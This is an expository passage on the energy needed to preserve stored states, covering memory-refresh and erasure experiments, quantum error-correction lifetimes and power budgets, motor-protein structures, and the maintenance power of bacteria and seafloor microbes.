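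Classical memories can repair themselves without a shared clock. Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule still works when cells update at independent random times, and Gács later proved the same for a one-dimensional construction. For quantum memories that rely on active repair, Drechsler and colleagues know of no such proof in any number of dimensions, if the rule must be the same at all places and times and every part of the system is subject to noise. They did prove that the four-dimensional memory works in continuous time, but only with a shared clock, in the form of a repeating cycle of clearing local registers, reading the checks and making corrections. Stahl and colleagues suggest that if independent cells cannot reliably synchronise themselves, such memories may need synchronisation as a resource in addition to the fuel for repair.

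## Laboratory experiments on the cost of keeping a state

Chiuchiù and colleagues in Perugia measured the energy needed to refresh a stored bit, whereas experiments on the thermodynamics of memory usually measure the energy needed to change one. They combined measurements of a single refresh with a mathematical model of how a bit decays between refreshes.

### Refreshing with a cantilever

The experiment used a cantilever, a flexible V-shaped strip 200 micrometres long with one end fixed and a tiny magnet glued to the other. It sat in a vacuum at room temperature, and a laser beam reflected off the tip measured how far the strip bent. At the strip's nominal stiffness, thermal noise made the tip fluctuate by about 0.2 nanometres. An electromagnet in front of the tip could repel the magnet, making the strip effectively softer and the fluctuations larger.

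Each refresh began with 0.5 volts on the electromagnet. The experimenters lowered the voltage steadily to zero, which stiffened the strip and narrowed the tip's range. This narrowing has the same effect on the tip as a refresh has on a drifting bit. They then switched the voltage straight back to 0.5 volts and let the tip's range widen again. The tip's relaxation time was about 20 milliseconds.

Chiuchiù and colleagues calculated the work from the recorded motion of the tip, averaging about 500 runs for each duration of the refresh. Fast refreshes gave off more heat than slow ones. As the refresh slowed down, the heat fell towards the theoretical minimum,

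kT ln(σ_f/σ_i)

where σ_f is the spread of the tip's position just before the refresh and σ_i is the spread just after it. Halving the spread therefore takes at least kT ln 2, the same as resetting an unknown bit. The slow refreshes matched this formula for several different amounts of narrowing.

The cantilever had only one well, so it never held a bit that could be lost. Chiuchiù and colleagues therefore calculated the error rates by solving the equations for a particle in two wells with a barrier of 8 kT between them, then combined those rates with the energy per refresh.

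### Whether the energy can fall to zero

Frequent refreshing alone cannot make the energy needed to preserve a bit for a fixed time, with a fixed chance of error, as small as we like. Chiuchiù and colleagues concluded that it could, if the bit was refreshed often enough.

Suppose that each refresh narrows the spread to half of the well's natural spread, σ_w. Let τ_w be the time the particle takes to relax inside its well. By their formula, refreshing once every τ_w takes 0.53 kT. Refreshing ten times in the same period takes 1.26 kT in total, and refreshing a hundred times takes 1.47 kT. Each refresh takes less energy because the particle has had less time to spread, but the number of refreshes grows faster than the energy of each one falls. For very frequent refreshing, the power settles at

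kT/(2τ_w) × (σ_w²/σ_i² − 1)

which is 1.5 kT per τ_w in this example. With a relaxation time of 20 milliseconds, that is about 3 × 10^-19 watts.

The power approaches zero only as σ_i approaches σ_w. Narrowing the spread to 99 per cent of its natural value takes about 0.01 kT per τ_w, but it hardly changes the state, so the bit's stability still comes almost entirely from the barrier. The barrier is enough if the bit only has to last for a small part of the barrier's lifetime.

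Their main example is much harder because the bit has to last a thousand times as long as the two wells take to reach equilibrium, and the barrier alone would certainly not preserve it that long. The refreshes must therefore turn back particles climbing towards the top of the barrier. The energy formula leaves this out because it treats each well as a parabola, which has no top. According to the bound of Horowitz and colleagues, turning these particles back takes free energy whenever the natural jumps continue between refreshes. The formula therefore does not show that the energy can reach zero for storage beyond the barrier's lifetime.

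The formula also omits some energy that the experimenters could recover. When the voltage returns to 0.5 volts, the sudden softening gives energy back to the electromagnet. Counting this energy reduces the limit in the half-width example from 1.5 kT to about 1.1 kT per τ_w, which exactly matches the bound of Horowitz and colleagues.

A simpler way to keep the tip's range narrow is to leave the electromagnet off. The stiff strip then holds the tip in that range at equilibrium, without using power. Refreshing takes energy only because the well has to be soft between refreshes.

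### Friction and a quantum limit

In practice, friction keeps the energy required above zero. A refresh approaches the minimum energy only if it is slow, and a slow refresh cannot be repeated at very short intervals. Chiuchiù and colleagues attributed the extra heat to friction inside the strip, heat flow caused by bending, drag, and losses where the strip was clamped. They also calculated that the energy for refreshes of limited duration can be orders of magnitude above the minimum.

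They proposed a second limit, on how long refreshing can preserve a bit. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle's position and momentum cannot both be exact. If the momentum has its normal thermal spread, the spread in position cannot be smaller than ħ/(2√(mkT)), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m is the mass. The particle therefore always has some chance of being on the wrong side after a refresh interval, and over enough intervals an error becomes likely.

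A micromechanical memory with wells about a nanometre apart and a refresh every 6.6 milliseconds has a narrowest spread of about 10^-19 metres, more than ten thousand times smaller than a proton. Chiuchiù and colleagues calculated that this memory could keep a bit for about two years with a one-in-a-million chance of error, or about 200 years with a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

Both lifetimes correspond to an error probability of about 10^-16 per refresh. That is roughly the rounding error of standard computer arithmetic, so the lifetimes may partly reflect the numerical method. They are also specific to one device, and a higher barrier would make errors rarer. The general conclusion that no refresh procedure works forever still agrees with the theory of energy barriers.

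### Tests of Landauer's bound

Physicists have tested the minimum energy needed to erase a state more thoroughly than the energy needed to keep one. The experiment with a laser-trapped bead in Lyon was the first test of erasure. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer used a trap that tracks a particle and applies electric forces to imitate two wells. The work required approached 0.71 kT in their slowest erasures, close to the theoretical minimum. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues tested nanomagnets, which are closer to the bits on a hard disk. They reset the magnets by applying magnetic fields in two directions, and calculated the energy lost from how the magnetisation lagged behind the fields. The result agreed with Landauer's limit to within two standard deviations.

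These experiments measured the heat from one reset and did not take into account how long the bit had been stored beforehand. Jun and colleagues also ran a control in which they moved the wells in a similar way without reducing the number of possible states. This control could be done reversibly, which supports the theoretical claim that handling a bit without erasing it need not dissipate energy.

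The measured heat also excludes the energy used to run the apparatus. A laser trap exists only while the laser is on, and even one milliwatt of laser light carries about 2 × 10^17 kT per second. The Lyon bead is a passive memory only if we leave out the power that maintains its energy landscape. A nanomagnet needs no power to maintain its barrier, because the barrier comes from the material.

### Building and maintaining a protein structure

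Some structures need power both to form and to persist. Duarte, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *Energetic gradients emerge in developing motor-microtubule structures*, measured the power used at each stage. They worked with microtubules, stiff protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding, and kinesins, motor proteins that walk along the tubes and use one ATP molecule per step. They had modified the motors to join in pairs under light. Motors inside a disc of light paired up and dragged the tubes into a star-shaped structure called an aster, with the most motors near its centre.

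A fluorescent protein measured the local concentration of ATP, the fuel. The protein's brightness under two colours of light changes when it binds ATP, so the ratio of the two brightnesses gives the concentration. It started at 500 micromolar and fell to about 350 after four minutes and about 100 after twenty.

Duarte and colleagues calculated how fast each aster used ATP from the rate of this fall. Consumption usually peaked early, at between 3 × 10^8 and 8 × 10^8 molecules per second, or about 25 to 65 picowatts at 20 kT per molecule. It then fell to a steadier level as the aster stopped changing much in size. *Fundamental Power Requirements to Build or Maintain Biochemical Gradients*, a thesis chapter from the same laboratory, reports nearly ten times as much power during early formation as at late stages.

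The chapter suggests that building the structure takes more power than maintaining it. Diffusion constantly spreads the motors outwards, so maintaining the aster means carrying them back. Building it means carrying in more than diffusion takes away. Suppose there are N motors with diffusion coefficient D, and their concentration falls exponentially from the centre over a characteristic distance λ. The minimum powers are then

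maintaining: N kT × D/λ²

building: 3N kT × (rate at which λ shrinks)/λ

One minute after the light came on, λ was about 413 micrometres and shrinking by 11 micrometres per second. With D at 40 square micrometres per second, building took about 340 times as much power as maintaining. Less than eight minutes after the start, λ was 118 micrometres and shrinking by only 0.2 micrometres per second, and the ratio had fallen to 1.8. The chapter presents these as rough estimates because they rest on approximate fits to one aster.

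The calculation shows that building the motor gradient can take far more power than maintaining it, but this does not explain the tenfold fall in measured consumption. If there are about a billion motors, as the chapter estimates, the minimum power for building the gradient at one minute is about four million ATP molecules per second, around one per cent of the measured peak. For the late stage, Duarte and colleagues estimate that the minimum power for maintaining the gradient is about a tenth of the measured power. They suggest that the motors use much of their fuel to build and maintain the gradient. Their estimates of the power needed to contract the network and drag the tubes through the fluid are about a hundred thousand times smaller than the measured power.

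Motors may use much of the ATP just to walk, since every step uses fuel, however little it helps hold the gradient. A billion motors each using one molecule a second would use more than the measured total.

Other changes could have reduced the measured power at late stages. The fuel was running low, and its breakdown products slow the motors. Duarte and colleagues added up the consumption over the aster's volume, which shrank. ATP diffusing in from outside hid some of the consumption, probably more once a steep ATP gradient had formed. An experiment that held the fuel supply constant would better test the difference between building and maintaining a structure.

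### Quantum memories that outlive their parts

Quantum error correction provides the clearest laboratory examples of active repair. A logical qubit is stored across several physical qubits, and it passes the break-even point when it lasts longer than they do. A code's distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored value without any check detecting them.

Google passed break-even with a distance-7 surface code, a two-dimensional relative of the toric code, on its superconducting Willow processor. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) reports that the memory used 101 qubits: 49 for data, 48 for checks and four to remove leakage, in which a qubit escapes into states other than 0 and 1. Each cycle had a 0.143 per cent chance of a logical error. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, against 119 for the best physical qubit. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System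 Stack* (2026) points out that Google worked out the errors after the run ended. The experiment showed that the checks preserved enough information to recover the qubit, but it did not correct the qubit during the run. In a separate distance-5 experiment, a decoder kept up with 1.1-microsecond cycles for up to a million cycles, with an average delay of 63 microseconds.

The longest lifetimes come from neutral atoms. In *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026), Atom Computing and collaborators held ytterbium atoms in focused laser beams, from which each atom escaped after 10 to 16 seconds on average. They replaced missing atoms every cycle and refilled the store of spares every twentieth cycle. The information lasted much longer than the atoms, with a fitted lifetime of 225 seconds for a distance-7 code.

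The 225-second figure is extrapolated from runs that lasted only about a minute. It also comes from a repetition code, which protects against phase errors but not bit flips, and so cannot protect a complete quantum state. The same team ran a toric code, which protects against both, for up to 90 cycles. Its logical error rate was about 0.6 per cent per cycle for one kind of error and 3 per cent or more for the other.

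The toric-code experiment also demonstrates entropy export. Without new atoms, the store of atoms ran out after about 15 cycles and the error signals climbed rapidly. With a refill every ten cycles, the error signals stayed steady apart from a small rise after each refill, which slightly disturbed the stored atoms. The measurements and resets removed this added noise over the next few cycles.

Tham, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes*, used a chain of 40 barium ions at the company IonQ. Their best code stored two logical qubits in 26 ions and used other ions for the parity checks. The logical qubits' lifetime of 3.95 seconds matched that of the physical qubits within the uncertainty. The team discarded runs in which it detected leakage, but its simulations suggest that resetting the leaked ions instead would have raised the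 error rate by only 10 to 17 per cent.

*Demonstrating Noise-adapted Quantum Error Correction With Break-Even Performance* (2026) reports that a three-qubit code on an IBM processor roughly tripled the average lifetime compared with the device's average physical qubit, though some individual qubits may last longer.

| Memory | Logical lifetime | Lifetime of the parts | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
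| Google, surface code | 291 microseconds | 119 microseconds (best qubit) | 1.1 microseconds |
| Atom Computing, repetition code | 225 seconds (fitted) | 10.5 to 15.6 seconds (atom survival) | about 0.6 seconds |
| IonQ, 26-ion code | 3.95 ± 0.68 seconds | 3.84 ± 0.48 seconds | about 63 milliseconds |
| IBM, three-qubit code | 740 microseconds | 220 microseconds (average qubit) | not given |

(The lifetimes are not strictly comparable, because the teams defined them differently. The cycle time for IonQ follows from its published lifetimes, and the one for Atom Computing from the length of its runs.)

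Quantinuum's trapped-ion processor Helios had the lowest error rate per cycle among these recent experiments. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored one logical qubit in 73 physical qubits and found about five logical errors per million cycles. Each increase in distance, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, reduced the error rate about twelvefold, compared with about twofold for Google. The estimate for distance 7 is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each. Lavasani and colleagues do not report a lifetime, so this memory is not in the table.

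Much of their improvement came from better removal of leakage. They used laser pulses to drive leaked ions into short-lived states, from which the ions usually fell back to 0 or 1 by emitting light. The light carries away entropy, much as a reset does. This method of removing leakage reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

A memory can also correct errors without a computer to interpret the checks. In *Passive quantum error correction of photon loss at breakeven*, Shirol, van Geldern and colleagues (2025) stored a qubit in microwaves inside a superconducting cavity. A steady drive and a second, lossy quantum circuit continuously reversed the loss of photons, and the qubit lasted about 5 per cent longer than the photon-loss limit. They call the method passive because nothing measures the errors, but in thermodynamic terms it is active repair because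 it needs a continuous drive. *Autonomous quantum error correction beyond break-even and its metrological application* (2025) reports an 18 per cent improvement over the best physical qubit in a similar system.

### Power for cooling and decoding

There appears to be no published measurement of the total power used by a running logical memory, but engineering models give some idea of the scale. *A Carbon-Aware Quantum Computing Framework for LCA-Driven Sustainability in Quantum Cloud Services* (2026) scales up an existing superconducting experiment to 100 logical qubits and estimates that it would use about 113 kilowatts, including 64 for the refrigerators' compressors and 43 for the error-correction electronics. The estimate is based on only seven physical qubits per logical qubit, far fewer than a surface code uses.

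Google's distance-7 memory produces 48 check results in each cycle. Even if all were completely random, erasing them at room temperature every 1.1 microseconds would take at least 1.3 × 10^-13 watts. The modelled system uses about 1.1 kilowatts per logical qubit, nearly 10^16 times as much. No plausible correction for the differences between the two designs would close this gap.

Most of this power goes to the compressors that cool the processor and the electronics that control and measure the qubits, rather than to repair itself. The compressors have to run even if no errors occur, and the electronics have to work in every cycle, so a lower error rate would reduce the theoretical minimum but might not save much electricity.

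Moving check results out of the refrigerator also takes far more than the minimum energy. *CryoZip* (2026) estimates that sending one bit from the stage at 4 kelvin to room temperature takes 0.92 picojoules. That is about 24 billion times the minimum for erasing a random bit at 4 kelvin, 3.8 × 10^-23 joules. If all the transmitter's energy becomes heat at the cold stage, pumping that heat into a room at 300 kelvin takes at least another 74 times as much energy. The cold stage can remove only about 1.5 watts of heat, so heat from the electronics limits how many qubits a refrigerator can hold. One remedy is to correct the simplest errors inside the refrigerator and send out only the check results for the rest. *Pinball* (2025) describes a circuit that does this with a peak power below 0.56 milliwatts.

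Decoding also uses considerable power. Lavasani and colleagues tested neural-network decoders on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, where the faster one took 0.35 milliseconds per cycle for the distance-7 code. They tested speed and accuracy, not energy use, but the processor is rated at up to 700 watts, so decoding one cycle could take about a quarter of a joule. Erasing all 36 check results from that cycle would take at least 10^-19 joules at room temperature. A smaller chip designed for decoding would use less energy than the H100.

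*Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) models a much larger machine, with a million physical qubits that store data in electron spins. With a conventional processor as the decoder and 15-microsecond cycles, decoding takes about 100 kilowatts, comparable to the machine's baseline power. Erasing one random bit per physical qubit in each cycle would take at least 2 × 10^-10 watts. In these machines, the decoder uses many orders of magnitude more energy than Tanabe's minimum, which excludes decoding.

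## Measurements on living cells, active and dormant

A living cell has to keep several things steady that decay at very different speeds. Ions (charged atoms) leak through its outer membrane all the time. In growing bacteria, a strand of messenger RNA lasts for minutes and a typical protein for about a day. DNA is much more stable, and at body temperature any one of its purine bases (the letters A and G) falls off about once in a thousand years.

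Maintenance power is the free energy that a cell uses per second to stay alive and intact without growing. In the theory of Horowitz and colleagues, the power needed to hold something away from equilibrium is proportional to how fast it relaxes. Most of a cell's maintenance power should therefore go to offsetting leaks and replacing short-lived molecules. ATP supplies much of this energy, at about 10^-19 joules per molecule.

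### Pirt's extrapolation to zero growth

In 1965 the microbiologist John Pirt found a way to estimate maintenance power from growing cells. The cells live in a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium flows at the same rate as the culture flows out. The population settles at a growth rate that replaces the cells washed away, so adjusting the flow sets the growth rate. Plotting how fast each cell uses sugar against growth rate gives a straight line. Extending the line to zero growth gives the rate at which a cell would use sugar if it only maintained itself.

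Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, give a formula based on such experiments with many species. The energy a cell uses between one division and the next, in billions of ATP molecules, is

27 V^0.97 + 0.39 t V^0.88

where V is the cell's volume in cubic micrometres and t is the time between divisions in hours. The first term is for building the new cell and the second is for maintenance. A cell of one cubic micrometre uses about 108,000 ATP molecules per second on maintenance, or 1.1 × 10^-14 watts. If it divides every hour, this is only 1.4 per cent of its energy use. If it divides every 69 hours, maintenance takes as much energy as building.

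The method's weakness is that all the measured cells are still growing. Kempes, van Bodegom and colleagues (2017), in *Drivers of Bacterial Maintenance and Minimal Energy Requirements*, point out that extending the straight line to zero growth assumes that cells there still behave in some ways like fast-growing ones, whereas a starving cell shuts down whatever it can. They distinguish Pirt's maintenance rate from the endogenous rate, at which cells use energy after some period of starvation, and from the basal power requirement, the least power a cell can survive on. The basal requirement should be the lowest of the three and is the hardest to measure.

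The source of a cell's energy also complicates the measurements. Bradley, Amend and LaRowe (2018), in *Bioenergetic Controls on Microbial Ecophysiology in Marine Sediments*, compare Pirt's model, in which cells maintain themselves on food from outside, with Denis Herbert's, in which they burn their own substance. Pirt's equations allow a cell to go on consuming food after the food has run out. In Herbert's model, a cell can survive without food, but only until it has used up too much of itself. Such a cell isn't in a steady state, so its survival for a week is weak evidence of how much power it would need to survive indefinitely.

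### Measuring cells that have stopped growing

Electrical current provides a more direct measurement. In *Mechanistic study of a low-power bacterial maintenance state using high-throughput electrochemistry*, Ciemniecki, Ho and colleagues (2024) kept the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* without oxygen, in conditions where it could not grow. They gave it sugar and a small molecule that repeatedly picks up electrons inside the cell and carries them to an electrode. The bacterium can break down sugar this way only as fast as the electrons leave, so the current measures its metabolic rate.

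After a week, cultures with this power source had lost less than 90 per cent of their living cells, while cultures without it had lost about 99.9 per cent. The researchers had also stained the cell walls with a fluorescent dye, which growing cells would have diluted with new wall material. The staining pattern stayed the same for seven days, so the population was surviving without growth rather than replacing dead cells with new ones.

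Each surviving cell passed about 1600 electrons per second, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 860 to 3100. At half an ATP molecule per electron, this is about 800 ATP molecules per second, or roughly 9 × 10^-17 watts. This power is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the values Pirt's method gives. When Ciemniecki and colleagues supplied less of the carrier molecule, fewer cells survived, but each survivor used about as much power as before. This suggests that the cells, though still slowly dying, were already close to the least power they could live on under these conditions.

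### Pumps and leaks

A cell's membrane separates different concentrations of ions. The potassium concentration inside the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, is about 30 times that of a common laboratory broth. The inside of the cell is also electrically negative relative to the outside, usually by 80 to 140 millivolts. Ions leak across the membrane in the direction that lowers their free energy, and pumps move them back.

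Terradot and Danos (2026), in *Unity and Diversity of Intracellular pH Maintenance Mechanisms*, derive the minimum power this takes. In a steady state, the pumps have to replace all the free energy that the leaks dissipate, so

pumping power ≥ the sum, over all kinds of ion, of the net leak × the free energy each ion loses

This is the general bound on holding power, applied to a membrane. It doesn't depend on the species, the fuel or the design of the pumps.

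At the leak rate that Kempes and colleagues use, a bacterium of one cubic micrometre lets in about 2800 protons (hydrogen ions) per second. If each proton loses 5.4 kT, the energy of a 140-millivolt drop, pumping them out again takes at least 15,000 kT per second, or about 6 × 10^-17 watts. This is close to the total power that Ciemniecki and colleagues measured, although they studied a different species.

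Real pumps use more than the minimum because they move a whole number of ions for each unit of fuel. A pump that moves four ions per ATP molecule converts about 89 per cent of the ATP's free energy into pumping work at 140 millivolts. At 100 millivolts it still uses one ATP for four ions but does less work on each, so its efficiency falls to 64 per cent. At 170 millivolts it cannot pump at all, because moving four ions would take more energy than the ATP provides. Terradot and Danos conclude that only a cell adapted to an unchanging environment could reach perfect efficiency. They suggest that this is why cells have evolved so many kinds of pump.

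The bound also helps explain which ions cells keep inside. Very different kinds of cells contain a lot of potassium and little sodium. Membranes let potassium through more easily, so holding it far from equilibrium takes more power than holding sodium equally far. A cell therefore uses the least power to maintain a given voltage when it keeps potassium fairly close to equilibrium and pumps out sodium more strongly. In a negatively charged cell, potassium close to equilibrium is highly concentrated inside. Terradot and Danos obtain the observed pattern from this difference in leakage alone, without assuming that sodium is poisonous.

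Terradot and Danos's estimates of the actual power are less certain than the bound, because they depend on how leakage changes with voltage. Under one standard formula, the Eyring model, holding a voltage stronger than −140 millivolts takes more than the entire respiratory power of a moderately growing *E. coli* cell, which is about 3 × 10^-13 watts. The other standard formula, by Goldman, Hodgkin and Katz, gives much lower values. Terradot and Danos take this as a sign that evolution has favoured membranes whose leakage follows the Goldman-Hodgkin-Katz formula.

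### A voltage that needs no power

Part of the voltage can exist without pumping. Proteins and nucleic acids carry a net negative charge and are too large to cross the membrane. They attract positive ions into the cell and keep negative ones out until every ion that can cross has reached equilibrium. The inside is still negative, but no ion has a net tendency to leak, so maintaining the voltage takes no power. This is called a Donnan equilibrium, and Terradot and Danos find that the range of voltages possible this way grows with the amount of trapped charge.

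Their equation gives a voltage of about −23 millivolts for a cell that holds 0.2 moles per litre of trapped negative charge in surroundings containing 0.1 moles per litre of salt. Reaching −140 millivolts would take about 23 moles per litre of trapped charge, far more than a cell could contain.

A Donnan voltage needs no power because the ions are at equilibrium, and for the same reason it can't do any work. Cells make ATP and import nutrients using the energy released when protons flow back in, but at Donnan equilibrium that flow releases no free energy. A dormant cell could perhaps let its ions relax to this state and keep a weak voltage without using energy, but it would have to rebuild the proton gradient before using it again.

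### Estimating the leak from physical constants

Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate the power of a dormant cell by calculating how often heat opens a pore in its membrane. The membrane is a double layer of fatty molecules called lipids. To open a pore wide enough for an ion, lipids in both layers must move apart at the same time, which takes about 0.6 electronvolts, or 24 kT. The chance of this at any one spot is about 4 × 10^-11. With about 20 million lipids in the membrane, the average number of open pores is 0.0008, so a pore is open less than a thousandth of the time.

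While a pore is open, ions rush through it and dissipate about 4 × 10^-12 watts. Multiplying by 0.0008 gives an average of 3 × 10^-15 watts. Mehta and Kondev convert this to 1000 ATP molecules per second, but at their own figure of 10^-19 joules per molecule, the result should be 30,000. They compare it with the measurement by Ciemniecki and colleagues, which they give as 1000 ATP molecules per second in one place and 30,000 in another. The original experiment supports a value of about 800. The corrected estimate is nearly 40 times the measured value, although the paper describes a close match.

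Much of the gap arises because Mehta and Kondev use the lowest viscosity that a liquid can have. They note that using the real viscosity of water makes the answer ten times smaller. It is then about four times too high, which is good for a calculation of this kind. But the result depends exponentially on the energy of a pore, so changing that energy by 0.06 electronvolts, a tenth of its value, changes the predicted power tenfold. The calculation makes leakage a plausible main use of energy in a dormant cell, but it cannot predict how much power a particular cell uses.

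The exponential dependence also means cells could save a lot of power with slightly tighter membranes. Adding 6 kT to the energy of a pore would cut this leakage, and the pumping it requires, about 400-fold.

### From laboratory cultures to the seafloor

*Power limits for microbial life* (LaRowe and Amend, 2015) cites a compilation of laboratory values for maintenance power that range from 0.019 to 4700 × 10^-15 watts per cell, a factor of about 250,000. The values come from different species and conditions, and most are for growing cells. Laboratory rates also have to be fairly high to be observable within a reasonable time.

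Mud under the open ocean provides a much longer natural experiment. LaRowe and Amend studied a site in the South Pacific where sediment builds up by about a millimetre every thousand years and very little food reaches the bottom. They fitted a curve to the amount of organic carbon at each depth to estimate how fast microbes were consuming it. Multiplying this rate by the energy released when the carbon reacts with oxygen gave the power available in each cubic centimetre. Dividing that by the number of cells counted there gave between 0.5 and 35 × 10^-19 watts per cell, mostly below 5 × 10^-19.

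The carbon figures are weak below about 30 metres, because the measured amount of carbon hardly changes there and the rate comes mainly from the shape of the fitted curve. Oxygen still disappears at those depths, which suggests that microbes are active. It disappears around ten times as fast as the carbon model predicts, so the deepest cells could have about ten times as much power as LaRowe and Amend calculated.

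Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020), in *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*, extended this approach to all the seafloor sediment laid down in the past 2.6 million years. They divided the ocean floor into a grid and modelled the breakdown of carbon, the energy it released and the number of cells at each point. Together, the microbes use about 37 gigawatts. The median power for a single cell is 3.3 × 10^-20 watts overall, 2.2 × 10^-18 watts where there is oxygen and 1.5 × 10^-20 watts where microbes produce methane. When Bradley and colleagues varied the uncertain inputs, the overall median stayed between 1.4 × 10^-20 and 10.2 × 10^-20 watts.

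| Cell or estimate | Power per cell (watts) | ATP molecules per second |
|---|---|---|
| Highest laboratory value | 4.7 × 10^-12 | 47 million |
| Pirt's method, cell of one cubic micrometre | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 108,000 |
| Thermal pores, Mehta and Kondev | 3 × 10^-15 | 30,000 |
| *P. aeruginosa* without growth, Ciemniecki and colleagues | 9 × 10^-17 | 800 |
| Lowest laboratory value | 1.9 × 10^-17 | 190 |
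| Seafloor median, Bradley and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^-20 | 0.3 |
| Preventing chemical decay, LaRowe and Amend | 10^-21 | 0.01 |

(Except for *P. aeruginosa*, the last column assumes 10^-19 joules per ATP molecule. For the seafloor cells it is an upper limit, because no cell turns all the energy of its food into ATP.)

The lowest laboratory value may not come from an ordinary culture. Bradley and colleagues put the lowest culture-based estimates at about 100,000 times their own median, which would make those estimates around 3 × 10^-15 watts.

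The median for seafloor cells is about 8 kT per second, or at most one ATP molecule every three seconds. This is only slightly more than the theoretical minimum power for keeping one two-well bit 99.9 per cent reliable when the bit escapes its well once a second. A cell has millions of molecules, so energy barriers must be holding almost everything in a seafloor cell in place, and the cell can actively maintain very little that decays within seconds.

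Ritort (2026), in *Heatomics*, puts the power of one working ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, at about 10^-18 watts. The median seafloor cell could run one ribosome only about 3 per cent of the time, even if it did nothing else. Ritort also gives the heat output of the human body as about 1 watt per kilogram and that of the brain as about 10. A seafloor cell with a typical volume of 0.03 cubic micrometres uses about a thousandth of a watt per kilogram. The human figures include movement, thought and keeping warm, so they don't measure maintenance alone.

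### Supply is not the same as need

All the seafloor figures come from dividing the available power by the number of cells. Ciemniecki and colleagues criticize this kind of estimate for assuming that every counted cell is active and for often relying on an educated guess about how many of them use a particular nutrient. If only one cell in ten were active, each active cell would have ten times the calculated power. Bradley and colleagues tested errors in the number of cells, but only up to 50 per cent.

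The supply might also be too small to maintain the population, which LaRowe and Amend acknowledge could be shrinking extremely slowly. There is good evidence that at least some of the cells are alive. Microbes in sediment up to 16 million years old still contain ribosomes, and most microbes in samples from 219 metres below the seafloor took up food when researchers gave it to them. But this doesn't show that each cell can live indefinitely on the average supply.

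The lowest laboratory value is nearly 600 times the median, so even a hundredfold error would leave the median below it. The evidence that seafloor life uses very little power is therefore strong, but the exact minimum is uncertain.

### What the repairs take

Kempes and colleagues calculate the power for each kind of repair by multiplying the number of molecules by the rate at which they break down and the energy needed to replace one. An average bacterial protein has 308 amino acids, and joining each one takes about four ATP molecules, so replacing the protein takes about 1200. A small cell with 100,000 proteins and an average protein half-life of 23 hours would need about 1000 ATP molecules per second. If the half-life were 166 hours, the longest reported in the same growing bacteria, the cell would need about 140 per second.

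Seafloor cells don't replace their proteins nearly this fast. If the median cell used all its power for this, it could replace one protein an hour, and would take about 12 years to replace 100,000. Cells can survive such slow replacement because proteins can last much longer than they do in a growing cell. Outside cells, their half-life is about 20,000 years. Growing cells break down many proteins they no longer need, and their own activity damages others. With a 20,000-year half-life, the same small cell would need only one ATP molecule every two hours for protein replacement. A slower metabolism therefore reduces the amount of repair needed as well as the power available for it.

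Starving cells also have fewer molecules to maintain. Kempes and colleagues cite reductions of up to 95 per cent in protein and 65 per cent in RNA. They calculate that the largest share of maintenance power goes to repairing proteins in the smallest bacteria and to RNA in the largest. In energy-starved seafloor microbes, the most active genes are those for protein turnover, and DNA repair genes are also quite active.

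DNA repair probably takes little power. Tomas Lindahl and Barbro Nyberg measured the loss of purines from DNA in 1972, and at the rate they found, a genome the size of *E. coli*'s loses about 12 purines a day at 37 degrees Celsius. If each repair takes a hundred ATP molecules, the total would be about one molecule every 70 seconds, less than a twentieth of the seafloor median. In cold sediment it would be hundreds of times smaller. Other kinds of damage would add to this, but DNA decays so slowly by itself that repairing it takes far less power than maintaining a voltage.

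Leakage is the hardest energy demand to meet with such a small supply. At the proton leak rate that Kempes and colleagues use, even a cell of 0.03 cubic micrometres would need nearly 90 ATP molecules per second, more than 250 times the seafloor median. Seafloor cells must therefore have much tighter membranes, much weaker gradients, or both. If the protons leak mainly through thermal pores, then according to Mehta and Kondev's calculation, raising the energy needed to form a pore by about 6 kT would reduce the leak enough.

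Experiments on starving bacteria also suggest that maintaining the membrane is important for survival. In *P. aeruginosa*, Ciemniecki and colleagues found that non-growing cells tolerated conventional antibiotics but not those that attack parts of the membrane. *Analysis of proteome adaptation reveals a key role of the bacterial envelope* reports that starving *E. coli* died about four times more slowly in a medium with little salt. Fewer ions were available to leak into the cells, so the cells needed less power to pump them out.

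If a cell could stop its leaks entirely, slow chemical decay would set the minimum power it needs. One example is racemisation, in which the left-handed amino acids that make up proteins gradually turn into a mixture of left- and right-handed forms. To estimate the power needed to prevent this, LaRowe and Amend divided the lowest laboratory value, 1.9 × 10^-17 watts, by 200, a ratio taken from earlier work on microbial metabolism, and got about 10^-19 watts. They then divided by another hundred, because laboratory values seem to be about that many times too high for natural settings, and arrived at 10^-21 watts.

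The second division is hard to justify, since amino acids racemise at a rate that depends on their chemistry and temperature, not on how well the cell is fed. Without it, the estimate is about three times the seafloor median, and most seafloor cells could not keep up with the damage. LaRowe and Amend describe their figure as a rough calculation that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Bradley and colleagues found that fewer than 0.02 per cent of seafloor cells live on less than 10^-21 watts, which fits the lower figure but doesn't establish it.

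### Shutting down completely

Some organisms stop their metabolism altogether and so need no power. Certain bacteria form endospores, which are dry, tough-walled cells that can survive for thousands of years, according to *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*. Tardigrades, eight-legged animals less than a millimetre long, curl up and lose nearly all their water. In 2016 Megumu Tsujimoto and colleagues reported that tardigrades from Antarctic moss had revived after 30 years at −20 degrees Celsius, and that one of them later reproduced.

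The longest reported dormancy in an animal is far longer, at about 46,000 years. In 2023 Anastasia Shatilovich and colleagues described roundworms (nematodes) they had revived from Siberian permafrost of that age. The age comes from plant material frozen near the worms, so it is correct for the worms only if no younger ones had got into the sample.

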